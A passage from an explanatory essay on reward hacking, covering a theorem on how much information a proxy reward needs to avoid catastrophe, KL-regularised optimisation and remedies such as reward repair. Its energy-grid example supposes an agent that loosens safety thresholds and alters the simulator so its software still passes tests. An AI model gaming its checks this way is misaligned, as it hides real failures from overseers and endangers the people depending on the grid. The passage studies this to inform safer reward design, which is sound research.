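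A repaired reward is still a single number, so repair changes which moves are in the kernel but does not shrink the kernel. Editing a reward model's weights, as HARVE does, has the same limitation. In the insulin task, further training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repair had not removed every harmful direction.

### How much information does a capable optimiser need?

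A designer who corrects the reward each time the agent exploits it may never finish. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent would need an impractical amount of information about the goal. Their argument concerns rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them.

One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent can prevent them by loosening the safety thresholds. It can then change the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The designer can forbid both tricks after noticing them, but there may be far too many others to list in advance.

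Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected value is below some threshold V between two baselines. One baseline is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the goal or the environment. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does little good or harm. The other is the result when an agent that knows the environment perfectly maximises a reward unrelated to the goal. They expect this to be much worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world for arbitrary ends.

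They prove that, to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the best chance that an agent who knows the environment has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two coins. One lands heads with probability V. The other lands heads with probability v, which is the expected true reward from optimising the unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. For example, if V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits.

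The division by p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If one outcome in a million turns out to be attainable, the designer would have to list about a million safe outcomes to expect one of them to be attainable.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger numbers for a coding agent by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, not on the length of its full description. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to identify one, and terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

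The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one reveals nothing about any other. Many goals have much more structure. If the goal is a weighted sum of 100 known coordinates and each weight takes 10 bits to specify, 1,000 bits determine the value of every outcome. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, but still assume that the groups' values are independent of each other. The result is therefore most worrying for goals that nobody can reduce to a manageable list of coordinates.

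Another assumption is that the designer fixes the proxy without learning anything about the environment. Reward repair doesn't fit this assumption, because people judge what the agent actually does and don't have to plan for every outcome that might have been attainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that learning people's preferences while the agent is in use might reduce the risk without limiting the agent.

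### Why a constrained optimiser needs less

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with the policies that are best for someone who knows nothing about the goal or the environment, and choose among them at random. The agent then maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the random choice,

where λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive λ give a better expected result than the random choice. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

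This happens because a small λ shifts probability towards policies that score well on the proxy. The true reward changes by about λ times the covariance between proxy and true reward among the starting policies. A proxy with a positive covariance therefore helps at first, even if optimising it fully would be disastrous. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly rely on a correlation between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour.

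The theorem shows only that some improvement is possible. The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't determine which λ a designer should choose. Limiting the agent also means giving up some of the benefit that a more capable one could provide.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What someone has to know |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The level of every important feature, and the right weights |
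| Minimum requirements | The level of each protected feature, and an acceptable minimum |
| Tracking the most and least sensitive features | The level of every feature, its cost and its effect on the goal |
| Stopping when the goal falls | Whether the goal is falling, and whether the proxy is the cause |
| Regularisation or worst-case optimisation | A reasonable base policy, and how well the proxy correlates with the goal under it |
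| Reward repair | Which of two records of behaviour is better |

A school that already suspects exam preparation is harming understanding can test understanding and set a minimum for it without deciding how to weigh it against exam results. If experts can recognise good work but can't define it, reward repair makes better use of what they know.

Most of these remedies work only against losses that someone can measure or recognise. Staying close to a base policy limits every large change, so it can also prevent losses that nobody has thought of, as long as ordinary behaviour avoids them. Weakening the incentive has a similar effect, and in the homeowner's case the best bonus was zero.

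Designers can also combine remedies. Liu and colleagues suggest using the worst-case weights, those that would hurt an agent most, to decide what to ask people about. Designers would then ask about features they might not have thought to check.
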